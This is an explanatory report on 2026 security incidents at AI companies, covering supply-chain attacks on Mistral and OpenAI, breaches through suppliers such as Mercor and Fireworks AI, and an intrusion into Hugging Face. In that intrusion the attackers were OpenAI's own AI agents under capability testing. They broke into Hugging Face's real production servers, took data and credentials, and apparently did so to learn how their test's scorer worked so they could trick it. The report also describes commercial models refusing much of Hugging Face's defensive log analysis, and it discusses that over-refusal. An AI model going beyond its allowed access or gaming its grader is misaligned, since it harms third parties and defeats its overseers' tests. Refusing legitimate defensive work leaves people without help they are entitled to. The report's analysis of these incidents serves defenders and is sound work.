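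Australian police give a lower estimate for the whole campaign, saying it potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because the police figures are minimums and investigators may differ on what counts as a compromised organisation. By either estimate, the group had far more stolen keys than a few people could use. It worked with extortion and ransomware gangs, and it ran a contest for other hackers and said it would buy access from them. The criminals who stole a company's key could therefore be different from those who took its code.

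Police arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. They face 14 charges between them, and no court has yet ruled on the charges. The arrests may not end the attacks. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group describes TeamPCP as a community of individually skilled people and "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator". Its self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that he stopped taking part in March, before the attack on LiteLLM. If that is true, other people carried out the May campaign.

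Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security who has followed the group, thinks language models have made it much easier to turn a published attack technique into a working campaign. He believes this has produced attackers who can do serious damage without the discipline that used to come with that ability. The May campaign fits his description fairly well, because the attackers got through a trusted project's release process but then exposed the attack by breaking the tests.

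### Mistral's contaminated packages

At Mistral, the malware reached one developer's device. Contaminated versions of Mistral's packages appeared on npm at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, less than three and a half hours after the first bad TanStack release, and stayed there for 188 minutes. A contaminated Python package followed shortly after midnight and was available for about three hours. These packages are software development kits, which customers build into their own programs to send requests to Mistral's models.

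The npm versions did nothing, because they referred to a file that did not exist. The Python version, however, ran whenever a program on a Linux machine loaded the library, and then searched the machine for credentials, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). Most servers run Linux, so the attackers could have stolen credentials for a customer's live product as well as those on a programmer's laptop.

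Reading Mistral's public source code would not have revealed the problem, because the bad Python version had no matching change in Mistral's repository and no record of a release, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a public security advisory. Somebody had uploaded it to PyPI without going through Mistral's normal release process, whereas at TanStack the attackers had corrupted the company's own release process.

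Some users of Mistral's models were safe because their software never loaded the Python library. LiteLLM, which TeamPCP had compromised in March, sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead, according to its *Security Update*. Mistral AI told everyone who had installed the bad version to replace every secret that the affected machine could reach. It also told them to look for copies in private package stores and saved system images, since removing a package from PyPI does not remove it from caches. Its advisory does not give the number of customers affected.

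### The code for sale

TeamPCP then offered a collection of Mistral's internal code for $25,000 on a criminal forum. It claimed to have about 450 repositories, totaling about 5 gigabytes, with code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid within a week.

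Mistral confirmed that the attackers had temporarily compromised a code management system and contaminated some of its packages. According to TechRadar, the company said that the affected data was not part of its core code, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments.

Much of this is compatible with the sellers' claim. Mistral accepts that outsiders reached some of its repositories. The dispute is over how much they took and how important it was, and the only public claims on either point come from interested parties. The figure of 450 stolen repositories, which TechRadar reports as fact, comes from the people who were trying to sell them.

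If the names on the sellers' list of archives are genuine, the contents appear to include internal versions of Mistral's tools for running and fine-tuning models, an evaluation of chatbot security, and assistants for finance and legal work, according to Clubic. One name refers to a 2025 request for proposals involving the drug company Pfizer, which suggests commercial documents may have leaked, though nothing indicates that anybody broke into Pfizer. Mistral's spokesperson said the attackers had also sent a sample, which contained code for managing customers, subscriptions, billing figures and data exports.

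Mistral may well be right that none of this code is critical, if that means code it needs to build or run its models. A rival would learn little about training from a billing system. But the code could matter more to Mistral's customers, because an intruder would search the parts that manage accounts and export data for a way to reach other people's data. It would help to know whether Mistral has checked those parts for flaws since the theft.

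The price gives slight support to Mistral's account. TeamPCP asked at least $50,000 for GitHub's code but only $25,000 for Mistral's, and said the Mistral price was negotiable. The methods behind a leading developer's models ought to be worth far more. But criminals cannot easily approach the companies that would value stolen code most, and TeamPCP may have wanted quick money. A low price also lets many more people buy the code.

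On 17 September, someone again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Mistral denied any intrusion, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. Amir (2026) pointed out in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on offer closely resembled the code leaked in May. The most likely explanation is therefore that someone was reselling the May code, in which case Mistral's denial would be true and the code could still be genuine. The repositories' histories could help settle this, since changes dated after mid-May would point to a second theft.

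If it was a resale, the promise to sell to only one buyer meant very little. Mistral could replace the stolen keys in May, but it could not take back the code. If it had paid the $25,000, it would still have had only the thieves' word that they had kept no copy.

### OpenAI's signing certificates

OpenAI published its account on 13 May, two days after the attack. The attackers had used malware on two employees' devices to get into a limited number of internal repositories that those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the attackers took "only limited credential material" and no other information or code. The company found no evidence that they had reached users' data or production systems, or altered its software. It cut off the infected machines, ended login sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories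 and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Macs, iPhones, Windows and Android. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers had copied them, but it acted as though they might have. That was the only safe assumption, because a copied key works exactly like the original.

A developer signs an app with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the developer's name. Before opening the app, a Mac checks the signature to establish whose app it is and whether it has been changed since signing. The check cannot detect whether a thief used the key. Apple has a second check, called notarisation, for apps downloaded from the web. The developer sends the signed app to Apple, which scans it for malicious code and records its approval if it finds none. By default, a Mac will not open a downloaded app that lacks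 this approval.

A thief with OpenAI's Mac certificate could have written a password-stealing program that looked like ChatGPT and signed it as OpenAI. The thief would then have had to get it notarised, which would have worked only if Apple's scan missed the malicious code. OpenAI's statement refers to "impacted notarization material", so the thief may have had what was needed to submit the app in OpenAI's name. A Mac would have accepted the notarised app as OpenAI's, but the thief would still have had to persuade people to install it, perhaps through an advertisement or a fake download page, because the certificate gives no access to OpenAI's website or update service. OpenAI warned users about unexpected installers from such places.

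OpenAI first worked with Apple to block any new notarisation with the old certificates. After that, a thief could still sign a fake app, but Macs would refuse to open it unless the user overrode the warning. Genuine apps kept working because they already had Apple's approval. A thief could also have had a fake approved before the block, so OpenAI reviewed everything notarised under the old certificates and found nothing unexpected.

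Revoking the certificate is a more drastic step, because Macs then stop trusting everything signed with it, including the genuine apps. OpenAI expected revocation to block new downloads and first launches of its existing apps. Revoking it on 13 May could have stopped ChatGPT from opening for ordinary users. OpenAI therefore set the revocation for 12 June, which gave users 30 days to install versions signed with a new certificate, mostly through the apps' own update function. Older versions of the ChatGPT and Codex apps, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser would get no updates after that date and might stop working. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any sign of misuse.

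This was a sensible order. The main risk during those 30 days was that somebody would click past the warning on a fake app, as people do. A criminal who can count on that hardly needs OpenAI's certificate, because the same people would also click past the warning on an app with no valid signature. OpenAI's reasoning is less complete for Windows. The company told Windows users they did not need to do anything, but its explanation relies on notarisation, a check on Macs, and it did not describe what would have stopped a forged Windows program in the meantime.

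### The setting that two machines lacked

This was OpenAI's second such incident in about six weeks. At the end of March, an attack on Axios, another shared software library, had affected a certificate and notarisation material for the company's Mac apps, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI then sped up its rollout of several defences, including a setting that makes a computer refuse recently published packages. Outsiders spotted the malicious TanStack versions within about 20 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have been long enough to avoid them.

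OpenAI was introducing the new configuration in phases, and the two infected machines did not yet have it. The company acknowledged that the configuration would have prevented the download. Few companies volunteer that kind of detail, and the admission makes the rest of the statement more believable.

A phased introduction is also normal, because blocking new packages can interrupt people's work and a company may want to try the setting on a few machines first. But machines that could open repositories containing signing certificates should have been among the first to get it, especially after an earlier attack had exposed one certificate. It is also unclear why certificates for four platforms were still in those repositories in May. OpenAI listed better protection for the credentials in its release pipeline among its measures after March, so it may have been partway through moving them.

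### How far each attack got

Once the worm had a credential that allowed publishing, it spread from Mistral to Mistral's customers automatically. The contaminated packages were public within hours of the first TanStack release, which left Mistral little chance to intervene. At OpenAI, as far as the company could establish, the attackers could read some repositories and copy some keys. To harm users with a signing certificate, they would have had to make a convincing fake app, get Apple to notarise it and find victims. That would have taken time, during which OpenAI blocked notarisation.

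Customers who loaded Mistral's bad Python package on Linux ran malware. OpenAI's users only had to update their apps, and forged OpenAI apps remained only a possibility. A good forgery of ChatGPT might have fooled far more people than the Mistral package, which was online for three hours, and it would have targeted the general public, who are less likely than programmers to read security advisories.

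Neither company found any changes to its models or the servers that run them. People using a Mistral model that week would have had the same answers as before. The risk was to companies that had built Mistral's library into their own products. If one of those companies had its cloud keys stolen, its customers could be harmed too.

It can take more than two days to find out how far an attack like this has spread. The malware also ran on build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, a minute after the first bad packages appeared. The company replaced its credentials and thought it had found them all, but it had missed one, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). On 14 May an intruder used that credential to start copying all the company's repositories. A ransom demand followed the next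 day, and Grafana Labs refused to pay.

Grafana Labs' engineers then spent weeks checking for damage. They froze all non-critical changes, scanned 1,200 repositories, and found and reversed changes the intruder had made through automated accounts. The company nevertheless states that its codebase "was not altered". It presumably means the code it delivers to users, because Mandiant, which it hired to check, found no evidence of tampering there.

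OpenAI announced on 13 May that it had replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories. At the time, Grafana Labs still believed it had replaced all of its own. OpenAI had outside investigators and may have been more thorough, but its statement was early, and a single overlooked key would have made it wrong.

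## The intrusion into Hugging Face's production servers, July 2026

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder moved through the servers that run Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, datasets and small demonstration apps called Spaces. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". On 20 July, OpenAI found out that the intruder was a group of AI agents whose hacking ability it was testing, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

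Hugging Face had suffered a smaller break-in in 2024, when it detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had read some of the secrets users keep there (Dataconomy, 2024). It revoked the affected tokens and urged users to adopt ones with narrower permissions. The agents in the 2026 intrusion got much further into the company's own machines.

### From an uploaded dataset to several clusters

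When somebody uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open it so that visitors can preview and search it. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited weaknesses in the program that opens them. At first this only let the agents read files, including credentials, from the machine running the program. Later it let them run their own code.

Hugging Face has to open strangers' files because its business is hosting them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said pipelines that open such files get almost no security scrutiny because companies treat them as plumbing, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

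The agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of underlying machines, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and its clusters (groups of machines that run programs as one pool). One credential belonged to a shared account that had administrator rights on several clusters because of a configuration mistake. The agents used it at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze. They had also found a key to Hugging Face's private network, and that Sunday they used a similar key to reach 181 devices on it, which does not mean they got into those devices.

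OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the agents ran code on 41 production dataset workers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as 41 servers, but a worker is one running copy of the program that processes datasets, and a machine can run several, so there may have been fewer than 41 machines. The noze summary mentions eleven machines where the agents had established themselves.

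OpenAI and Hugging Face also differ on how much the agents controlled. OpenAI confirms administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged program in another, which is less than Hugging Face's timeline describes. Hugging Face could check the agents' activity against its own server logs, so its account is probably more complete on this point.

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions from the incident, a figure often quoted as 17,600. They run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. About 4,900 of them date from before 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) notes that the company later corrected its timeline to distinguish the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days inside its own infrastructure.

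The count also covers only the actions investigators could recover. They took these from logs on an outside service where the agents had been running code, then matched them with Hugging Face's own records, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

### What the agents read and copied

On 16 July Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The list grew as the investigation continued. According to Dubach's account of the timeline, the agents got into five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the tests the agents were taking. They also reached dataset search logs, an internal database and one stored secret containing 136 keys. The company's controls blocked 84 other attempts to reach stored credentials and cluster keys.

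OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and got into the company's internal messaging platform. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where other people could have read them.

Hugging Face found no bulk copying from the database, but that does not rule out all theft, and the four repositories were taken. The company gives away much of its software, so its private repositories presumably hold code it has some reason not to publish, such as the code that runs the site.

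Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI systems, read the agents' records and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Under either explanation, the agents had nothing to gain from altering other people's models.

### Why a changed model would spread

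An intruder would gain little by stealing the public models on Hugging Face, since anyone can download them. The greater risk is that an intruder changes one and people keep downloading it.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the nurses' assistant, had built it on an open model from Hugging Face, and its servers downloaded the latest version whenever a new machine started. If an intruder replaced the model on Hugging Face overnight, the assistant could be running the altered version by morning. Larkfield would find no trace of a break-in on its own servers, because the break-in happened at Hugging Face. Every other company that downloaded the model automatically would have the same problem. Larkfield could protect itself by keeping its own copy of a version it had tested, but it would then no longer get improvements automatically.

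A malicious upload can spread quickly even without a break-in. In May 2026 an impostor posted a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that contained password-stealing malware. It had more than 200,000 downloads and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list before Hugging Face removed it, according to VPNCentral's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo on Hugging Face Delivered Windows Infostealer*. The download count is not a count of victims, because automated systems also download files. Someone who altered a genuine model would start with all of its existing users instead of having to attract them from nothing, as the impostor did.

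Hugging Face also publishes software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software). A tampered package would spread much as Mistral's did in May.

Rohit Valia, who runs the AI security firm Tumeryk, told SC Media that organisations should test open models for changes in behaviour as well as flaws in code. He was recommending the kind of trust score that such testing produces, but he is right that scanning a model's code won't reveal altered weights. Testing can still miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger.

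### How Hugging Face checked for tampering

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and packages, which it described as "verified clean". The company had a better way to check its own software than its users' uploads.

To check its software, Hugging Face compared the digests of its published images and packages with the expected ones, and they matched. A digest is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different digest, and with a good method nobody knows how to make a second file with the same digest.

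This comparison is convincing as long as the intruder could not also change the list of expected digests. It cannot detect a change made before the digest was first recorded. If an intruder alters the source code, the company's build system will produce a harmful package and record a digest that matches it. Hugging Face therefore also reviewed its code history. According to noze, the company confirmed that the agents had gained write access to its repositories, but found no unauthorised changes to the code, its branches or the automated build process.

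That does not quite fit OpenAI's account, in which the agents modified a private Hugging Face repository on 13 July and opened a draft pull request. The company's automated checks then ran the agents' code, which contacted an outside address. The request was later closed, its branch was deleted, and nothing from it was released. Hugging Face presumably means that no unauthorised change survived or reached users.

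Hugging Face had good reason to check the digests even though nobody had merged the pull request. An unmerged request can still contaminate a release, as happened at TanStack.

Users' models are harder to verify because their owners can legitimately replace them at any time, so Hugging Face has no fixed list of correct digests. It can look for changes made with stolen credentials or at suspicious times. But the agents had also found the login credentials of 14 users in a public dataset, and those accounts could make changes on the site. If the agents had used one of these accounts to replace its owner's model, the change would have looked like the owner's work. Nothing suggests that they did, and the owners could check by comparing the public version with their own copy.

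Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a stronger protection, in which uploaders sign their files cryptographically. If the uploader keeps the signing key off Hugging Face's servers, an intruder who controls all of them still cannot sign an altered model. Signatures would not protect users whose software does not check them, or users of models from a developer whose signing key had been stolen.

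No independent investigator has publicly confirmed Hugging Face's findings. Hugging Face had help from outside forensic specialists, but METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, not the company's servers. Victims usually have to infer what an intruder did from the traces left on their machines. OpenAI, however, had the intruders' own records, and it agrees with Hugging Face on the most important point, that no altered code reached users.

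### Detection and cleaning up

Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the company realised that it had an intruder when several alerts turned out to be connected. However, according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several defences raised alerts, but the system gave them too low a priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The agents got in on a Saturday, and the security team cut off their access on Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that this did not reliably happen before.

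The team fixed the weaknesses in the dataset program, revoked the credentials that the agents had touched, and rebuilt the compromised machines by wiping them and reinstalling everything. Rebuilding is slower than removing the malicious programs one by one but much safer, because an intruder with full control of a machine can hide things where nobody will look.

The agents had found a key that Hugging Face's systems use to sign internal login tokens, and with it they could make new tokens that the systems would accept. Cancelling the stolen tokens would not have stopped this unless Hugging Face also replaced the signing key.

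The agents had also disguised the data they sent out. Investigators found only a quarter of the stolen secrets in an ordinary search of the logs, and found the rest after working out how the agents had encoded them. If they had stopped after the first search, they would have missed more secrets than Grafana Labs, which had missed only one. Hugging Face then replaced other secrets as a precaution, told its users to replace their access tokens and reported the incident to the police.

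### The models that refused to help

The logs contained more than 17,000 actions, too many to read by hand quickly enough to be useful, so Hugging Face gave them to AI models. By its own estimate, this reduced days of work to hours. It started with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked many of the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands.

In its later timeline, the company identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

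David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, argued that safety restrictions hamper American models while Chinese models have none, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). Security researchers had already complained that Anthropic's strongest models refuse too much ordinary defensive work, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. Hugging Face was more moderate, describing the refusals as a gap that defenders should plan for but saying this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

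When someone submits a set of working attack commands and asks how they fit together, the providers cannot tell from the request whether that person is the victim or wants to repeat the attack. A good explanation of an exploit gives the reader most of what they need to use it. The providers could ask users whether they are responding to an incident, but attackers would also say yes.

Whether refusals are useful when attackers can download a model like GLM-5.2 depends on how much better the commercial models are at attacking. A modest difference can decide whether an attack succeeds, as Hacktron's researchers found with two versions of Claude, so keeping the best models away from criminals may be worthwhile even when weaker ones are free. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, but that does not mean it could have carried out the intrusion.

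On 16 July Hugging Face reasonably complained that its own investigators had run into safeguards while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It suspected that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open model that had none. In fact, OpenAI had switched off its production filters for the test. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring in its public products would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe. OpenAI is assessing its own product, but if it is right, the incident is partly an argument for safeguards.

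As a compromise, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing give selected defenders access to more capable or less restricted models. It is not public whether Hugging Face had access to either. The trade in illicit accounts shows that unauthorised people get access to such programmes, and a company that has just discovered an intruder has no time to apply for one.

Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. This is good advice for a company with its own AI hardware and engineers. The refusals slowed Hugging Face's investigation somewhat but did not stop it. They would do more harm to a small firm that cannot run a large model, which seems to be the strongest argument for making vetted access quick and easy to get.

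### An attacker that works at machine speed

Some security engineers think people have exaggerated the AI's role. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames ordinary security failures, mainly on OpenAI's side. The noze summary makes a similar argument about Hugging Face, pointing to the shared account with too many rights, the signing key that a compromised program could read, and the network key left where the agents could find it. Many companies have made similar mistakes.

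The weaknesses were ordinary, but such weaknesses can last for years because an attacker has to do a lot of tedious work to find a combination that works. Most of the agents' actions failed, and a human attacker might have given up or gone after an easier target. On 11 July the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. The Hugging Face team concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

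Much of that speed came from the number of agents. About 700 took part in the attack, and they shared findings on a message board. After one agent designed a malicious dataset, hundreds were using the method within hours, according to METR. If a defender shuts out one agent, the others can still use what it has already shared.

The pace also leaves little time for people to react. The agents went from their first foothold to administrator rights on several clusters in a single Saturday. A skilled human team might manage that too, but companies will face many more such attacks if nobody has to direct them step by step. Someone who first reads the alerts on Monday can only investigate what happened. Paging a responder within minutes is much better, though a company may also need software that cuts off suspicious accounts automatically. Such software will sometimes lock out the company's own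 engineers, and at Hugging Face it could interrupt downloads that other companies' products depend on.

Agents that try everything make thousands of failed attempts, which leave far more traces than a careful human would. Hugging Face did have the alerts, but it also had to separate the agents' real activity from decoys, so more evidence did not necessarily make the attack easier to understand. AI tools like those that reconstructed the attack afterwards could be more valuable if they could do so during an attack.

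Hugging Face was also fortunate that the intruding agents were careful. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An extortion gang would have had no reason to do that. It is not public whether the agents' access to the servers would have let them replace a popular model, but they had two days to try.

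## Break-ins through suppliers: Mercor, Fireworks AI and Anthropic's Slack, 2026

Companies that build on Hugging Face's models mostly had to rely on its assurance that nobody had changed them. AI developers similarly depend on many suppliers. Contractors write and grade their training examples, cloud companies rent them processors, and other firms provide their chat, sales and recruitment software. A supplier usually needs some of the developer's data, or a key to one of its systems, to do its job. Someone who breaks into the supplier may get the same access.

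Businesses often have a specialist company host the models they use. In a profile of Fireworks AI for the investment firm Contrary, Bordeaux (2026) explains that many businesses want more control over their models but not the work of running them at scale. Fireworks, with 304 employees, does that work for more than 10,000 customers. Each customer saves the cost of a specialist team, but one company then holds many other companies' models, data and keys.

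A supplier with a small role can still hold data worth stealing. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations but no passwords, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. A criminal could use such details to write a more convincing phishing message. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), OpenAI's notice, first described the affected people as users of its developer service, but OpenAI corrected it in December to add a limited number of ChatGPT users.

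### Mercor's training data

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In early April 2026, it confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, the program that TeamPCP had compromised in March. According to Autodesk (2026), a design-software company whose name appears in the stolen data, the attackers first exploited a weakness in the automated build system of a free vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, then obtained the tokens for publishing LiteLLM. A weakness in a security tool could therefore expose an AI developer's data at Mercor even if the developer had never installed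 LiteLLM.

Mercor has confirmed much less than the criminals claim. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ had got the data. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believed TeamPCP had started working with the gang, which would explain how it got the data. Reports that the leak included AI developers' datasets and details of their secret projects were also unconfirmed.

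If those reports are right, a rival could use the leak to learn how a developer plans to improve its models. A large order for worked tax problems shows that the developer wants its next model to be better at tax, and the grading instructions show what it considers a good answer. The rival could also train on the problems without paying the experts.

Tampering with the data before Mercor delivered it would be a greater danger to users of the developers' models, because the developers would then train their next models on the altered data. Nothing public suggests that anyone did this at Mercor.

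In August, security researchers found on the dark web a collection of data from the LiteLLM attack, including credentials for many organisations. Autodesk, which appeared in the collection, investigated and found no sign of harm. Companies had had enough time to replace every key in the five months since the attack, but any company that had missed one was now exposed to anyone who found the collection.

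### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave only about 40 selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Outsiders got access through a third-party vendor's environment on the day Anthropic revealed the model, according to *Unauthorized group has gained access to Anthropic’s exclusive cyber tool Mythos* on AllMind, a site that summarises news for investors.

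Press reports have linked this access to the Mercor leak. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the breach extended beyond the vendor's environment. Neither that statement nor what Mercor confirmed to Nolan shows whether the two incidents are linked. A link is plausible, because leaked details about a developer's projects could help someone find a system they were not meant to know about.

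The outsiders used the model, but there is no indication that they copied its weights. Anthropic can end unauthorised use by closing the connection, but it could not take back copied weights. Even brief access could still do damage, because someone can ask such a model to find a flaw and keep the answer after losing access.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The credentials belonged to an employee, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. In a bulletin three days later, Fireworks said the intruder had reached evaluation-job settings, which can contain secrets, in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

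A month later, on 9 November, Fireworks added account and billing information to the list and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The October statement may have been an honest account of what investigators knew after three days, but customers would have been wrong to read it as an assurance that their models were safe.

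In the second intrusion, on 23 October, attackers broke into a Fireworks supplier, a cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program. Fireworks noticed the same day. By then, according to Greig, the intruders had reached internal data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Claims Journal reprinted the Bloomberg story as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

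Fireworks blamed the first intrusion on criminals who sell illicit access to language models, a business that security researchers call LLMjacking. Bloomberg reported that Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the second. Google's analysts found that some of these criminal groups only break in and then hand their access to others, who might want a customer's dataset even if a thief who mainly wants computing power does not.

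### Whether anyone stole weights from Fireworks

ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes Fireworks' bulletin as referring to "incomplete model weights and datasets", so the intruders in the first break-in did reach weights. Bloomberg took a less exact phrase, "incomplete models", from the bulletin, and UNN rendered it as "partially created" models.

In the passages that the press quotes, Fireworks mentions access and "impact" but does not say that the intruders copied the weights. The same intrusion led to the copying of Uber's data, so it would not be surprising if the intruders had copied weights too, but that is an inference.

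"Incomplete" could mean several things, and they differ a lot in value:

- **An unfinished training run.** Developers save a model at intervals during training. A thief can run one of these saved versions like any other model, though it will perform less well than the finished one.
- **Missing files.** Large models come in many files. A copy without some of them normally won't work. But if the customer had adapted a public model, the thief might fill the gaps with the matching files from the public version, because such adaptation often changes the weights only slightly.
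- **An adapter.** Many businesses leave a public model as it is and train a small set of extra weights to go with it. The extra weights do nothing alone, but a thief can download the public model and combine the two.

On the public evidence, the Fireworks case is only a possible theft of weights. Copying an unfinished model or an adapter would count as weight theft, but most people who worry about weight theft have in mind a leading developer's closed model. Fireworks' customers mainly run open models, so a thief would gain one customer's private improvements rather than a new level of capability.

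A copied adapter would help an attacker prepare a white-box attack on the customer's product, though the public model alone would already give the attacker a good start.

### What Uber and Notion lost

Uber had set up cloud storage for its work with Fireworks and oversaw the security itself. The attackers used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of drivers' licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses and dates of birth. Uber notified 149,346 people of the breach, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

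The store had alerts, but none went off. Uber's lawyer explained in a filing that the attackers had used valid credentials and data flows available to them through the compromise at Fireworks. The theft must have looked much like Fireworks' normal activity. An alert for unusual volume might have caught it, but only if Fireworks did not normally fetch large numbers of licences.

ITPro dates the attack on Uber's data to 7 October, a day after Fireworks first noticed the misuse of its credentials. If both dates are right, the intruder could still use the credentials to reach Uber's data after Fireworks knew about the intrusion. Fireworks may not yet have known how much the intruder could access. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks as soon as it heard about the breach on 9 October, but its data had already been attacked.

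Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models inside its product. It also used Fireworks to classify people's conversations with its AI assistant, so that administrators could see how their teams used the assistant. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that attackers had reached a small dataset, which at first seemed to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached real customer data, and two days later it confirmed that they had reached transcripts of the conversations.

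The breach affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and the great majority of the transcripts from them did not identify the writer or the workspace, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). But people paste passwords and keys into chatbots, so Notion searched the messages for keys to its own service and revoked them. It could not do the same for keys to other companies' systems, so it told users to replace those themselves.

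Notion says Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data. Fireworks says its services for running models keep no data by default and that it detected no effect on those services. Both statements could be true if Fireworks had stored the transcripts separately for the classification work, but doing so would still have broken the agreement as Notion describes it. Notion's notice does not explain why Fireworks had the transcripts.

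### From a read-only key to Cursor's users

The theft at Fireworks harmed Cursor's running product more than any other. Cursor, which SpaceX owns, makes AI coding tools. It had given Fireworks a read-only key to a store the two companies used to share data. Attackers got the key from Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.

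Some of those records contained working credentials. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attackers used these to get into other services that Cursor uses and copy old code, support emails and more credentials. After its monitoring detected the activity, Cursor revoked the key it had issued to Fireworks and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attackers already had a credential that let them publish extensions, which are add-on programs for Cursor's code editor, to the company's marketplace.

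Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that on 29 October they used it to publish an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which the marketplace served as a legitimate update. The altered copy was available for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

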